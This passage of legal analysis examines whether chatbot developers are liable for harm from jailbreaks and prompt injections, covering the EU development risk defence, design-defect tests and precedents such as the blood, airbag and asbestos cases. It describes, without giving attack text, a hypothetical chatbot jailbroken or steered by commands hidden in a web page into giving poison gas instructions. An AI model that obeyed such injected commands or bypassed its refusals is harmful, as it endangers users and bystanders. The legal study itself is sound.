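On one reading, "or" lets the company rely on either time, so it succeeds by proving that the defect was undiscoverable in March. On the other, the sale date applies to products that leave the manufacturer's control when it sells them, and the whole period of control applies to products that stay under its control. The company loses on this second reading, because by September anyone could have discovered the defect by reading the paper. If the neighbour had been hurt in May, both readings would have led to the same result.

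The developer's reading fits the text better. The word "or" also appears in recital 59 and twice in Article 18, so it is hard to dismiss as a drafting error. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. The legislators could also have written the stricter rule into Article 11 by using the construction in Article 7, on whether a product is defective. Article 7 refers to the moment the product left the manufacturer's control "where the manufacturer retains control" after sale, but Article 11 does not use this construction.

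The claimant can answer that the first reading makes the words about control almost redundant. Knowledge normally accumulates, so if nobody could have discovered a defect in September, nobody could have discovered it in March either, and a company free to choose its date would always choose March. The developer can reply that the extra words deal with defects introduced later, for example by an update in June, for which a March date would make no sense. That argument is reasonable, but it requires a court to read recital 52 as covering only those later defects, which the recital does not suggest.

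On balance, the stricter reading seems better for a hosted chatbot. It fits recital 52, and it matches Article 7, under which a court judges such a product's safety as of the moment the maker's control ends. It would be odd for a court to judge the product by what people expected in September but the maker's defence by what was known in March. Nobody can be confident until the Court of Justice rules. The Court will not decide on the English "or" alone, because all language versions of a directive carry equal weight, as Burton noted in his judgment (reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*).

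The choice matters less for software that customers run on their own computers. If the maker cannot update the software, the maker's control ends at the sale and both readings give the same date. If the maker can still supply updates, its control continues after the sale.

A big update can also reset the date on which a product counts as sold. Under the 2024 Directive, a substantially modified product counts as a new one from the time of the modification. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. A company that gives an old chatbot new abilities in chemistry may therefore be judged by the state of knowledge at the time of the update, even if a court accepts the reading that favours developers. An update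 that only repairs a filter would not reset the date.

### Does the defence suit software at all?

Izquierdo Grau thinks the defence should have almost no role in digital products, because injured people would go without compensation if makers of AI could rely on it. He wants courts to interpret it very narrowly, or legislators to remove it. He was writing about the Commission's 2022 proposal and the Council's amendments to it, but the proposal's wording on control and the state of knowledge was close to the final text.

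Izquierdo Grau also discusses products that learn and act unpredictably. He quotes Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, who predicted that the defence would "play a key role" for automated vehicles, particularly those with learning algorithms. He replies that unpredictability is a commonly known risk of AI, so a manufacturer cannot call it unknown. Recital 32 of the final preamble supports his view, since it provides that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The recital concerns whether a product is defective and does not mention the defence, but allowing the defence because the behaviour was unexpected would fit poorly with it.

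He then asks whether a maker could rely on the defence when an outsider exploits a security weakness that nobody knew about at the time of sale, much like a new jailbreak. He finds it "difficult to think of a vulnerability that could not have been detected or foreseen". He points to a planned European database of vulnerabilities and to the manufacturer's ability to repair products after sale. He considers such a weakness a risk that nobody had yet discovered, rather than one that nobody could have known about.

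The database is a weak reason because it would help developers learn about methods that somebody has reported, while the defence is meant for methods that nobody has. His distinction between undiscovered and unknowable risks is more useful. The developer must show that the state of knowledge did not allow anyone to find the jailbreak earlier. Showing that nobody had found it is not enough, since that is true of nearly every new jailbreak.

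Izquierdo Grau goes further and concludes that a manufacturer cannot use the defence at all while the product remains within its control, which would rule it out for hosted chatbots. The final text does not support this conclusion. Article 11(1)(e) expressly mentions the state of knowledge during the period of control, which would be pointless if control alone ruled out the defence. Article 11(2) does withdraw a defence from manufacturers that keep control of their software, but it is the separate defence that a defect arose after sale. His prediction that the defence will survive mainly for medicines and food may still be right in practice, because developers will rarely be able to prove what the defence requires.

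### Countries without the defence

Member states have never all accepted the development risk defence. According to Izquierdo Grau, Spain removed it for medicines and food, and France and Germany removed it for blood and pharmaceutical products. Germany's rule goes back to a 1976 medicines law passed after thalidomide. Finland and Luxembourg removed the defence for all products under the 1985 Directive. Their approach would deny it to the developer of any chatbot that counts as a product.

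The Commission's 2022 proposal would have stopped states from making such exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states, put the option back. Under Article 18 of the 2024 Directive, a state may keep an existing exception if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can also create a new exception or change an old one, but only if the measure is limited to specific categories of products, serves a public interest objective and goes no further than necessary. Recital 59 gives public policy, public security and public health as examples of such objectives.

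A government that wanted to remove the defence for AI would send the Commission a draft law and a justification. The Commission would have six months to give an opinion, and the government could not bring the law into force during that time unless the opinion came sooner. Izquierdo Grau expects this procedure to keep national rules fairly uniform, which seems optimistic because the opinion does not bind the state. He also warns that victims of similar AI products could end up with different rights in different countries.

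"AI" might be too broad a category, since it would include everything from chatbots to spam filters. A law covering only general-purpose chatbots sold to consumers would be easier to justify, on grounds of public health or the risk of people obtaining instructions for weapons. The state would also have to show that removing the defence was necessary. Because the defence almost never succeeds, a government could argue that abolishing it would barely affect developers, but developers could reply that abolishing it would also achieve very little.

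### Which chatbots come under the new rules

The 1985 Directive continues to apply to products that companies put on the market or into service before 9 December 2026. The new Directive originally covered products launched "after 9 December", which left out products launched on that day, but a correction in May 2026 included them. The hypothetical chatbot, on sale from 2027, comes under the new Directive.

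A chatbot launched in November 2026 comes under the 1985 directive and may remain under it for years, unless a later modification is substantial enough to make it a new product. This would give its developer two advantages. The developer could still dispute that the chatbot was a product, because the 1985 directive did not mention software. The old defence also depends only on the state of knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation, and does not mention a period of control. In the example of the method published in June, a developer under the old rules could rely on the March date without having to argue about the word "or".

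Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the new Directive into national law, so on 5 December none is late. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there will not be able to enforce the Directive directly against a private developer, because directives impose obligations on states. The person would have to sue under existing national law, which the court must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the national law's wording allows. A court could probably read "product" to include software. It would have more trouble reading a period of control into a statute that mentions only the date the product was put into circulation.

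### The British wording

The UK implemented the 1985 Directive through the Consumer Protection Act 1987, whose section 4(1)(e) words the defence differently. The producer has to show that, given the state of knowledge, a producer of similar products could not be "expected to have discovered the defect". When the Council adopted the Directive, the British government declared that it understood the defence in roughly this way.

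The Commission objected that this wording turned strict liability into negligence, because a producer could more easily show that its industry had taken the standard precautions than that nobody anywhere could have found the defect. The UK replied that its test was also objective and meant the same as the European one. The Court ruled against the Commission in its 1997 judgment. It noted that the Act put the burden of proof on the producer and set no limit on the knowledge that counted. No British court had yet interpreted the section as the Commission feared, and section 1 of the Act required judges to interpret it in line with the Directive.

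That was a narrow win for the UK, because the Court decided only that the Commission had not proved its case. Tesauro had admitted that the British wording contained "an element of potential ambiguity". In the blood case four years later, Burton considered himself bound to give section 4(1)(e) the European meaning, and he worked almost entirely from the text of the Directive.

Britain has since left the EU, and the 2024 Directive does not apply in Great Britain. If British courts keep to Burton's approach, the invented company will be judged against the most advanced accessible knowledge, as it would have been in Europe under the 1985 Directive. If they return to the words of the Act, the company could call other chatbot makers as witnesses and ask whether any of them would have been expected to find the method. Its record of testing every published jailbreak would then help its defence much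 more than it would under the European wording.

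## Known danger, unknown instance: the blood, drug, asbestos and airbag cases

A British developer may be held liable for a jailbreak even if other chatbot makers testify that none of them would have found it. The English Court of Appeal heard similar evidence in *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), a case about a pushchair accessory, and the retailer still lost. Other courts in Europe and the United States have heard cases against makers that knew about a danger in general but could not find it in the particular product. None of these cases involved an AI system, but they are the closest precedents for a new jailbreak.

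### A test nobody had thought of running

In November 1990, a 12-year-old boy was helping his mother attach a sleeping bag to his brother's pushchair. The bag had two elastic straps that joined behind the seat with a metal buckle. One strap slipped and sprang back, and the buckle hit the boy's left eye, costing him the central vision in it. An engineer acting as expert for both sides consulted three specialists in children's product safety, none of whom had heard of such an injury or imagined one. The first case on a public database dated from 1992 and was less serious. The engineer concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected a manufacturer in 1990 to recognise the danger.

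The judges accepted that Mothercare had not been negligent, but they found the product defective and rejected the development risk defence. Lord Justice Pill doubted that accident records are "scientific and technical knowledge". He thought the defence was about scientific advances that reveal something new about a product, such as how a material behaves. Lord Justice Chadwick reasoned, more convincingly, that a simple practical test would have revealed the danger without any later science, and that manufacturers had just not thought to run it.

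The law firm CMS criticised much of this reasoning in a note on the case. It objected that Pill seemed to rule out the defence whenever a product is defective, which would make the defence pointless, and that a national record of accidents surely does count as knowledge. It still thought the result could be right, because Mothercare could say that its ignorance was reasonable but had not proved, as it had to, that the defect was undiscoverable.

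A developer that points to the lack of any published jailbreak of the same kind is making Mothercare's argument about accident records. Typing a prompt requires no scientific advance either. On Chadwick's reasoning, the defence would fail for any jailbreak that a competent tester could have found in an afternoon, even if every company in the industry had overlooked it. The developer could fairly reply that a tester who considers how people use a pushchair would think to pull on the strap, but has no similar guide to which of countless prompts to try on a chatbot. That difference gives the developer some support when a skilled team needed months to find the method. The judges were applying the British wording of the defence, which may therefore help developers less than it first appears to.

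### Infected blood in England and the Netherlands

Nobody had noticed the danger that injured the boy, but specialists had known for years about the danger in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), which Mr Justice Burton decided in the English High Court. The claimants were 114 people who caught hepatitis C, a virus that can destroy the liver, from transfusions after 1 March 1988. They relied on strict liability and did not allege negligence.

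Doctors had known since the 1940s that transfusions could transmit hepatitis. Researchers identified the hepatitis B virus in 1964 and the hepatitis A virus in 1973, and Britain began screening all blood for hepatitis B in December 1972. By 1975 it was clear that something else was also infecting patients, which specialists called "non-A, non-B hepatitis". The American company Chiron identified the virus responsible in spring 1988 and another company presented a screening test in 1989, but Britain did not introduce screening until September 1991. About one bag of blood in 100 carried the virus, and before the test existed the blood services had no direct way to tell which bags were infected.

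Both sides agreed that experts knew some blood was infected. The blood authority argued that the defence should still apply if nobody could have discovered the infection in the particular bag. The patients argued that it should apply only if nobody could have known that blood carried the infection at all. The text of the 1985 Directive did not settle the question, because it mentioned neither discovering the defect "in the product", which would have made the authority's reading clearer, nor discovering the *risk* of a defect, which would have made the patients' reading clearer.

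Burton chose the patients' reading because the Directive was meant to make compensation easier to obtain. He held that a producer that knows of a risk "continues to produce and supply at his own risk", even if it cannot tell which items are dangerous. He relied partly on Advocate General Tesauro's opinion in the 1997 case against the UK, which expected producers to protect themselves against foreseeable risks by doing more research or buying insurance. Insurance works just as well against a danger the producer cannot detect. Burton accepted that a fault in occasional items could qualify for the defence once, while nobody knew of the underlying problem, but not after accessible information had revealed it.

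He also decided that, even on the authority's reading, the infection in individual donations became discoverable from 1 March 1990, so his broader rule changed the result only for earlier infections. The first test caught about 90% of donations carrying the most common strain of the virus, but only about 30% of those carrying other strains. That suggests a defect can count as discoverable even if the best available test would often miss it.

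A court in Amsterdam had reached the opposite result in 1999. The case is usually cited as *Hartman v Sanquin*, although Burton's judgment names the patient as Scholten. The patient received blood containing HIV during heart surgery. The donor had probably caught the virus so recently that the screening test could not yet detect it. The blood foundation put the chance of such an infection at one in a million. The court found the blood defective, because the public did not know about this small risk and was entitled to expect blood free of HIV. But it allowed the development risk defence, because a more sensitive test was not yet practical for screening.

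The Dutch court took the defence to cover risks that nobody could avoid or that nobody could know about, according to BIICL's *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*, a summary from a London institute for comparative law. The institute thinks this was wrong and prefers the English result. Burton was not persuaded by the Dutch decision either, and doubted whether the lawyers in Amsterdam had argued the point he had to decide.

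An Australian court had also excused a seller of oysters contaminated with hepatitis A. Everyone accepted that oysters could carry the virus, but there was no way to find it in the particular oysters on sale. Burton noted that the Australian statute refers to discovering "that defect" in the goods that caused the loss. Those words fit the seller's argument much better than the European text does.

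The government chose not to appeal against Burton's judgment because it did not want to subject the claimants to more uncertainty, although it thought an appeal could have clarified the law (Hansard, 2001). High Court judges have since disagreed with part of his reasoning in two cases about hip implants, *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018). They thought that the difficulty of avoiding a risk can sometimes matter when a court decides whether a product is defective. Their disagreement does not affect his interpretation of the development risk defence.

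On the Amsterdam approach, the invented company could admit that it knew about jailbreaks and still argue that no practical technique would have revealed this one. On Burton's approach, that admission would probably defeat the defence. His reasoning is more convincing. If a maker could rely on being unable to find the particular instance of a danger it knew about, the defence would protect the sale of products that the maker expects to injure some people. Those people would bear the losses from a risk that only the maker had known about.

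### The exploding bottle and the misfiring airbags

Burton found support in an earlier judgment of the BGH (1995), Germany's highest civil court. A bottle of mineral water had exploded as a nine-year-old girl was about to pick it up, and glass splinters reduced the sight in her left eye to 60%. The lower court thought that a hairline crack had caused the explosion and that no inspection system could catch every such crack.

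Staff inspected the company's refillable bottles several times, a machine shone light through each base and neck, and a chamber tested every bottle at a third more pressure than the drink would exert. These precautions gave the company no defence to strict liability. The BGH held that people had long known carbonated drinks could make a damaged glass bottle explode. The development risk defence covers only dangers that nobody could yet recognise, so it does not cover a known danger that inspection misses in a particular bottle.

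The German court also limited the defence to design faults, and held that a cracked bottle is a manufacturing fault. Burton disagreed with that limit. It would not stop a developer from using the defence, because a jailbreak weakness comes from the design, but the developer would still have to show that the danger could not have been recognised.

Until 2002, German strict liability did not cover pain and suffering, so the girl had to claim for that under ordinary tort law, where the quality of the inspections did matter. The BGH sent this part of the case back for another hearing. It observed that the plant handled 15,000 bottles an hour, so the later inspectors had to check four bottles every second for damage, dirt, filling and labels. They were unlikely to notice a chip a few millimetres wide. If the company could show that its checks were adequate and that the crack was invisible, it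 would owe nothing for pain and suffering. A developer's test records could likewise decide a negligence claim even if they were no defence to a strict liability claim. The number of tests would matter less than whether the testers had a realistic chance of finding anything.

The German airbag case is closer to a jailbreak, because the weakness involved software the maker believed it had fixed. The judgment appears in *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), published by the German accident insurers' association (DGUV). In April 2003, two side airbags went off in a moving BMW. The driver said that he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the soft verge, and that the airbags had injured an artery in his neck and caused a stroke.

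In 1999, BMW recalled earlier models in Mexico and the United States after their side airbags went off when they should not have, and gave them new control software. The driver's car had a further revised version of that software. The appeal court held that BMW had been entitled to trust this version to remove the risk. It found that in August 2000, when the car had been on the road since March, BMW first learned from a government study of 692 accidents that this model could be affected.

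The BGH overturned the decision and ordered a new hearing. It held that a maker can escape liability on this ground only if the general risk of its chosen design was undiscoverable, so BMW's ignorance of the specific fault in this model was not enough. The invented company is in a similar position. It had found jailbreaks, fixed them, and released a chatbot that it hoped was safe. Under the German rule, its earlier repairs are evidence that it knew about the general risk, and its confidence in the latest repair does not make that risk unknown.

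Like the European Court of Justice, the BGH refused to measure the "state of science and technology" by industry custom. An expert had said that carmakers could fit ultrasonic sensors to check whether the car was touching something before the airbags went off. The appeal court had dismissed this as expensive and beyond the state of the art. The BGH answered that a technically possible measure cannot be beyond the state of the art. A maker must adopt a safer design if it is ready for mass production and not unreasonably costly, but need not adopt one that exists only as a plan.

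The judgment also covers risks that a maker cannot remove. A court must then ask whether the product's benefits justify selling it at all. If they do, the maker must usually warn users, and a serious suspicion of danger to people's health is enough to require a warning. A developer that argues in Germany that jailbreaks are unavoidable may therefore have to explain why it released a chatbot with the dangerous ability at issue.

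### How American courts moved away from hindsight

American law has been more willing to excuse a danger that the maker knew about and could not remove. The American Law Institute set out the standard rule of strict liability in section 402A of its second Restatement of Torts, published in 1965. Under comment k to that section, an "unavoidably unsafe" product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives proper warnings. The comment's main example is the rabies vaccine, which could have severe side effects but protected people against a disease that kills almost everyone who develops it.

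Comment k would have suited the English blood authority well. But most US states have passed laws exempting blood from strict liability, so American patients usually had to prove negligence. The second Restatement requires a warning only if the seller knew of the danger or should have known of it through reasonable skill and foresight.

Some courts went further and judged makers with hindsight. They assumed that the maker had known everything discovered by the time of trial, and asked whether selling the product without a warning would then have been acceptable. The best-known example is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982). People harmed by asbestos sued companies whose products had allegedly carried no warnings before the 1960s. The companies replied that when they sold the products, nobody could have known asbestos was dangerous. This was doubtful, since a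 federal judge in Texas had found that the industry could have known by the mid-1930s.

The New Jersey court decided that the date did not matter. According to ELR's digest, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Prods. Corp* (1982), it treated the companies as if they had known of the danger, whatever the state of science at the time. One reason was that the judges expected trials about what scientists could have discovered to be expensive and to confuse juries. Courts could face the same difficulty in working out how long a hypothetical team would have needed to find a jailbreak. Under *Beshada*, a developer could not defend a failure-to-warn claim by arguing that a jailbreak was undiscoverable.

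The New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from its *Beshada* ruling two years later, in *Feldman v Lederle*. The claimant had taken an antibiotic as a small child, and it had discoloured her teeth. The maker, Lederle, said that nobody knew of this side effect when it issued its product literature. The court held that a drug company has to warn only of dangers that it knew or should have known about when it sold the drug, and it confined *Beshada* to its circumstances. But it judged the company by the knowledge of an expert in the field. It also required the company to prove that the information had not been reasonably available, because the company was better placed than the patient to show what was known and when.

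*Objections to the Development Risk Defence* (Stolker, 1990) already described *Beshada* as one of a few exceptions to the general American rule. But the New Jersey Supreme Court still cited the decision in a 2020 opinion for liability over dangers that were "undiscoverable at the time".

California reached a similar position to *Feldman* through two cases. *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) concerned DES, which doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriage and which injured some of the daughters born afterwards. The California Supreme Court extended the protection of comment k to all prescription drugs, partly because it feared that strict liability would keep useful medicines off the market. A drug company could still be liable for negligence, or for failing to warn of a risk it knew or could have known about.

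In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the same court applied the rule on warnings to asbestos and to products generally. A maker may show that a risk was unknowable in light of the best scientific and medical knowledge generally recognised when it sold the product. The court held that this still differs from negligence, because once a risk is known or knowable, a maker cannot escape liability by arguing that a reasonable company might have thought it too small to warn about.

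Massachusetts kept the hindsight rule until *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. The state's highest court then ruled that a maker was not liable for failing to warn of risks that it could not reasonably have foreseen at the time of sale or discovered through reasonable testing beforehand. The court held makers to the knowledge of an expert in the field and gave them a continuing duty to warn of dangers discovered after the sale. Baxter was still liable because the jury had also found it negligent.

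The third Restatement, published in the same year, supported the rule that Massachusetts adopted. It treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so a company cannot benefit from failing to test. It also puts the burden on the claimant to prove that the relevant manufacturers knew or should have known about the risk, as do California's standard jury instructions. New Jersey's approach to the burden in *Feldman* is closer to the European one. Who bears the burden could decide a jailbreak case, because the developer holds most of the evidence about how hard the method was to find.

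All these American disputes were about whether anyone could have known that a product caused a certain kind of harm, such as lung disease or stained teeth. Nobody suggested that a drug company could plead ignorance because it did not know which patient would react badly. If "risk" means a kind of harm, the hypothetical company knew the risk when it released the chatbot. It would do better to argue that no safer design was available, which is the sort of argument comment k allows for vaccines. It would first have to persuade a court to extend comment k well beyond the medical products to which courts have mainly applied it.

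A failure-to-warn claim would not help everyone harmed by the invented chatbot. The company could easily have warned subscribers that people can jailbreak it, but this would not have protected the neighbour in the stairwell, and the user who set out to defeat the refusal had little need for the warning. The victim of the prompt injection has a stronger claim, because a clear warning that web pages can contain hidden commands, with advice to check any safety instructions elsewhere, might have stopped that user from mixing the products.

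### How a jailbreak differs from a bag of blood

Ninety-nine bags in 100 were safe, and the blood authority could not tell which one was infected. A jailbreak weakness is in every copy of the chatbot, so the developer knows which copies are affected but not which words will expose the weakness. To apply Burton's reasoning, a court would have to treat a harmful conversation, like an infected bag, as one instance of a known problem. That seems fair, since he was concerned with who should bear a known risk, and this does not depend on whether the risk appears in some bags or in some conversations.

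The difference does help the developer at an earlier stage, when the claimant has to prove a defect. Burton could easily call an infected bag defective because he could compare it with the clean bags that the authority had meant to supply. A chatbot has no jailbreak-proof copy to compare it with. Burton expected defects to be harder to prove where every item is the same.

He also accepted that a known risk may not make a product defective if the public fully understands and accepts it. Patients had heard almost nothing about infected blood, and he gave no weight to what their doctors knew. Jailbreaks are much better publicised, so a developer could argue that chatbot users know refusals can be bypassed. This argument is weaker against the neighbour, who did not accept the risk and may never have used a chatbot.

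People look for jailbreaks deliberately, whereas patients received infected blood by chance. A patient who received a single bag had a 1% chance of getting an infected one, but a user who keeps rewording a request is like somebody who tests bag after bag until they find an infected one. A low failure rate is therefore less reassuring for a chatbot than for blood. It is also weaker evidence that the developer had no reason to expect harm, since the developer knew that users would keep trying.

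The developer can blame the attacker, but the blood authority had no one else to blame. That may matter a great deal when a court decides who caused the injury, but it does not make the weakness harder to discover. If anything, discovery is easier, because the developer can hire people to attack the chatbot before release. What they learn from one copy applies to every other copy, whereas the blood services could not learn whether one bag was infected by testing another.

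The blood authority also had less choice than a developer has. It had to supply hospitals, and patients who needed blood had no real alternative. Burton still held it liable. A company that sells a consumer chatbot can delay the release, remove an ability or limit who may use it, so a court following Burton would be unlikely to treat the company more leniently. An American court applying the reasoning behind comment k might be more receptive, because that reasoning gives weight to a product's benefits. But the company would have to show that those benefits depended on the danger. It could probably do so for general knowledge of chemistry, which a chatbot needs to answer ordinary questions. It would have more trouble showing that a chatbot needed such a weak refusal to be useful.

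### At what level does the danger count as known?

The strongest objection to using these cases against a developer is that Burton was considering a fairly specific danger. Doctors knew that transfusions caused a particular form of hepatitis. They had also known for decades that blood could carry infections in general, but that did not mean they knew about every virus that would turn up, such as HIV. According to *Transfusion-Related AIDS Liability*, American blood suppliers at first escaped negligence claims because people commonly thought that HIV from transfusions had not been a foreseeable risk in the early 1980s. A Colorado jury later found against one of them. A developer could say that a new jailbreak method is like HIV, a new danger that arrives by a familiar route.

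The history of "non-A, non-B" hepatitis supports the opposite conclusion. The first claimants in the English case became infected in the spring of 1988, before Chiron announced the virus. Specialists then knew only that some blood still caused hepatitis after screening had removed the cause they could test for. Burton considered that knowledge enough to defeat the defence. Jailbreaks that work by no known method are the same kind of category. Developers know that such jailbreaks exist and roughly what they do, but have not yet identified them.

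HIV also differed from hepatitis in what it did to patients, but a new jailbreak usually leads to the same harm as an old one, because the chatbot gives an answer that its maker had trained it to refuse. Courts could therefore reasonably group jailbreaks by the harm they make possible rather than by exact method. The German airbag ruling supports this approach, because the BGH looked at the general risk of the design and did not require BMW to have known about misfires in the new model.

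Some dangers would still be unknown even under so broad a description. Before anybody had shown that chatbots could obey commands hidden in web pages, the first developers whose chatbots did so may have had a real development risk. In Burton's terms, such a danger could qualify once. For ordinary jailbreaks and prompt injections, that opportunity probably ended around 2022 or 2023, when examples were circulating widely. A new one might arise if a chatbot turned out to have a dangerous ability that nobody had reason to suspect, or if attackers found a method that had nothing in common with earlier attacks.

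The invented company cannot rely on either possibility, because it expected users to ask for the gas instructions and to try to get round the refusal. The prompt injection used a new type of command, but people had hidden commands in web pages before. Courts following Burton or the BGH would probably reject the development risk defence in all three versions. A court following the Amsterdam decision might allow it if the company could prove that no practical test would have found the weakness before release.

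## How courts decide whether a design is defective

A claimant cannot assume that a chatbot is defective just because somebody jailbroke it, even where the development risk defence would fail. A developer would argue that its chatbot's refusals are like an ordinary front-door lock, which few people would call defective even though skilled burglars can pick most locks.

### California's two routes

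*Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), decided by the Supreme Court of California, concerned a high-lift loader, a machine like a very large forklift. Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator and lifting timber on sloping ground. When the load seemed to tip, he scrambled away and was hit by falling timber. He argued that the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers, which are arms that extend to the ground to steady a machine. The trial judge told the jury that a defective design had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the jury found for the manufacturer.

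The Supreme Court reversed the judgment and set out two tests for a design defect. A claimant has to succeed on only one. The consumer expectations test measures the product against what an ordinary consumer would expect in any intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Jurors may consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had.

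Under the risk-benefit test, the claimant must prove only that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The court gave the manufacturer this burden because the evidence on feasibility and cost is technical and the manufacturer holds most of it. That reasoning applies even more strongly to a chatbot, because an engineer hired by the claimant can measure a loader but cannot see which filters a company runs on its servers or which ones it considered and rejected.

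According to *Barker*, jurors judge the design with hindsight, and a company that took every reasonable precaution can still lose. A California developer therefore seems to gain little from proving that nobody knew the jailbreak method, except perhaps on whether a safer design was feasible. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan quotes the state's standard jury instruction, which refers to the feasibility of a safer design "at the time of manufacture". Jurors may therefore use what they now know about the danger, but they have to consider what the company could have built then. If a hosted chatbot changes every few weeks, the parties could also argue about when the company "manufactured" it.

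### What an ordinary user expects of a refusal

The Supreme Court of California restricted the consumer expectations test, which seems to favor injured people, in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). In January 1984, another car skidded into Terri Soule's Camaro. The left front wheel broke loose and smashed into the floor beneath her feet, and she fractured both ankles. The trial judge let the jury use the test, and the jury awarded her $1.65 million.

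The Supreme Court held that the instruction was wrong because ordinary drivers have no idea how a wheel bracket should behave in a particular oblique collision. It let the award stand, though, since the mistake had probably made no difference. Jurors can use the test only where they know from everyday experience that the product fell below minimum safety assumptions. The court's example was a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. In such a case, the manufacturer can't defend itself with expert evidence that the design was a sensible compromise. In other cases, jurors have to weigh the design's risks and benefits.

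The California Court of Appeal applied that limit in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026). Mallory Harcourt had left the key fob in her new Tesla with a door open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into drive and pinned her against a wall. She relied on consumer expectations alone, arguing that nobody expects a toddler to be able to drive off. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that an unexpected injury is not enough, because nearly every injury is unexpected. It doubted that consumers share any assumptions about how a car should guard against such unusual misuse. The trial judge had said that she "may be right" that the car was defective, but she lost because she had given up the risk-benefit test.

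After *Harcourt*, a lawyer would be unwise to bring a jailbreak claim on consumer expectations alone. Nobody learns from everyday experience how well a refusal should withstand a trick that no researcher has described. A chatbot that gives poison gas instructions in reply to a plain request is much more like the exploding car. The invented prompt injection falls in between. The user only asked for a summary of cleaning tips, and a juror needs no expertise to think that this should not put anyone in hospital, though the developer would say that how a chatbot handles hidden commands is a technical matter. *Soule* favours the victim of the prompt injection, because the court refused to exclude all complex products from the consumer expectations test and told judges to look at the circumstances in which the product failed.

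The neighbour in the stairwell has a different problem, because the consumer expectations test considers only what the consumer would expect. Ramakrishnan describes a case in which someone turned fertiliser into a weapon. A federal appeals court dismissed the victim's claim against the manufacturer, partly because the victim could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Likewise, the subscriber who jailbroke the chatbot got what he wanted from it. The neighbour would do better under the risk-benefit test, which in California covers danger to bystanders as well as users.

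In *Barker*, the court refused to reduce a manufacturer's responsibility because the public had low expectations of a dangerous product. It cited an earlier case in which a lawn mower's design could be defective even though the danger from its unguarded hole was obvious. The same reasoning could apply to a developer who argues that users have heard of jailbreaks and so expect little from refusals.

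### The Restatement's alternative design

Section 2(b) of the third Restatement is less generous to claimants than California's rule. To show that a design is defective, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Only foreseeable risks count, so the developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the jailbreak. As with the European defence, this argument has a chance only if the court focuses on the specific jailbreak method rather than the general risk of jailbreaks.

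Even in states that do not require claimants to prove that a safer alternative design existed, such a design is the most persuasive evidence they can offer. Arnold & Porter, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, expects design-defect claims over chatbots to "rise or fall" on whether a safer design was feasible.

The Restatement's commentary allows one exception, for products so dangerous and of so little social value that they may be defective even if nobody can suggest a better version. That might cover an app sold specifically to explain how to poison people, but it would not cover a general chatbot that millions of people use for homework and letters.

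### The European test

Under Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), whether a product is defective depends mainly on the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. This removes the American difficulty with bystanders, since they belong to the public as much as subscribers do. People may also be entitled to expect safer chatbots even if they know that chatbots can be jailbroken.

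Courts must consider all the circumstances. Those listed in Article 7 that bear on chatbots include reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, any ability to learn after sale, and safety requirements, such as those on cybersecurity. A prompt injection fits the description of a cybersecurity weakness fairly well, because an outsider takes over a system that somebody else is using. A jailbreak fits less well because the user is not breaking into anyone else's account, although the neighbour could reply that the refusal was meant to protect other people from the user.

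Recital 32, on products able to develop unexpected behaviour, helps claimants more directly. It refers to a legitimate expectation that manufacturers design software "to prevent hazardous product behaviour". A developer could reply that the recital is about products that learn after sale, whereas its model stays the same between updates and only the prompts are new. That is a fair reading of "develop". The expectation about hazardous behaviour is harder to limit this way, because a chatbot that explains how to make a poisonous gas is hazardous whether or not it learned to do so after sale. But a recital cannot create a rule of its own, so a court would use this one mainly to decide what the public is entitled to expect.

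The European Law Institute warns against treating an injury as proof of a defect, because some software errors are unavoidable. National courts will have to set the threshold for a defect. For example, the institute leaves it to them to decide whether the public may expect a chatbot never to advise a user on suicide.

European lawyers also disagree about whether courts may weigh risks against benefits. Germany's highest civil court made this sort of comparison in the airbag case, and the English judges in the hip implant cases were willing to consider how hard a risk was to avoid. The institute expects the dispute to continue until the Court of Justice settles it. If that court rules out the comparison, developers will no longer be able to argue that no better chatbot was possible, and claimants will find it harder to show what the chatbot lacked.

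The text seems to leave some room for comparing a product with better ones. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one exists or appears later. The word "sole" suggests that a better product can count alongside other evidence. A judge would probably also struggle to decide what people are entitled to expect from a refusal without hearing how well refusals can work.

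### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant in Europe would use the disclosure rules in Article 9 to find out what the company had tested and which safeguards it had left out. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, so a request for the company's tests of this refusal should succeed, but a request for every test it has ever run would probably fail. Judges can order the company to present the material in an easily understandable form, which matters when the evidence consists of millions of log entries. They can also protect trade secrets by restricting who attends a hearing or by releasing redacted copies. These measures would also help keep working jailbreaks from spreading, since the company's test records are likely to include some.

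The company can also ask the claimant for evidence. If the injured person was the user, the company might want to see whether they had tried the same request on other chatbots and how those chatbots responded.

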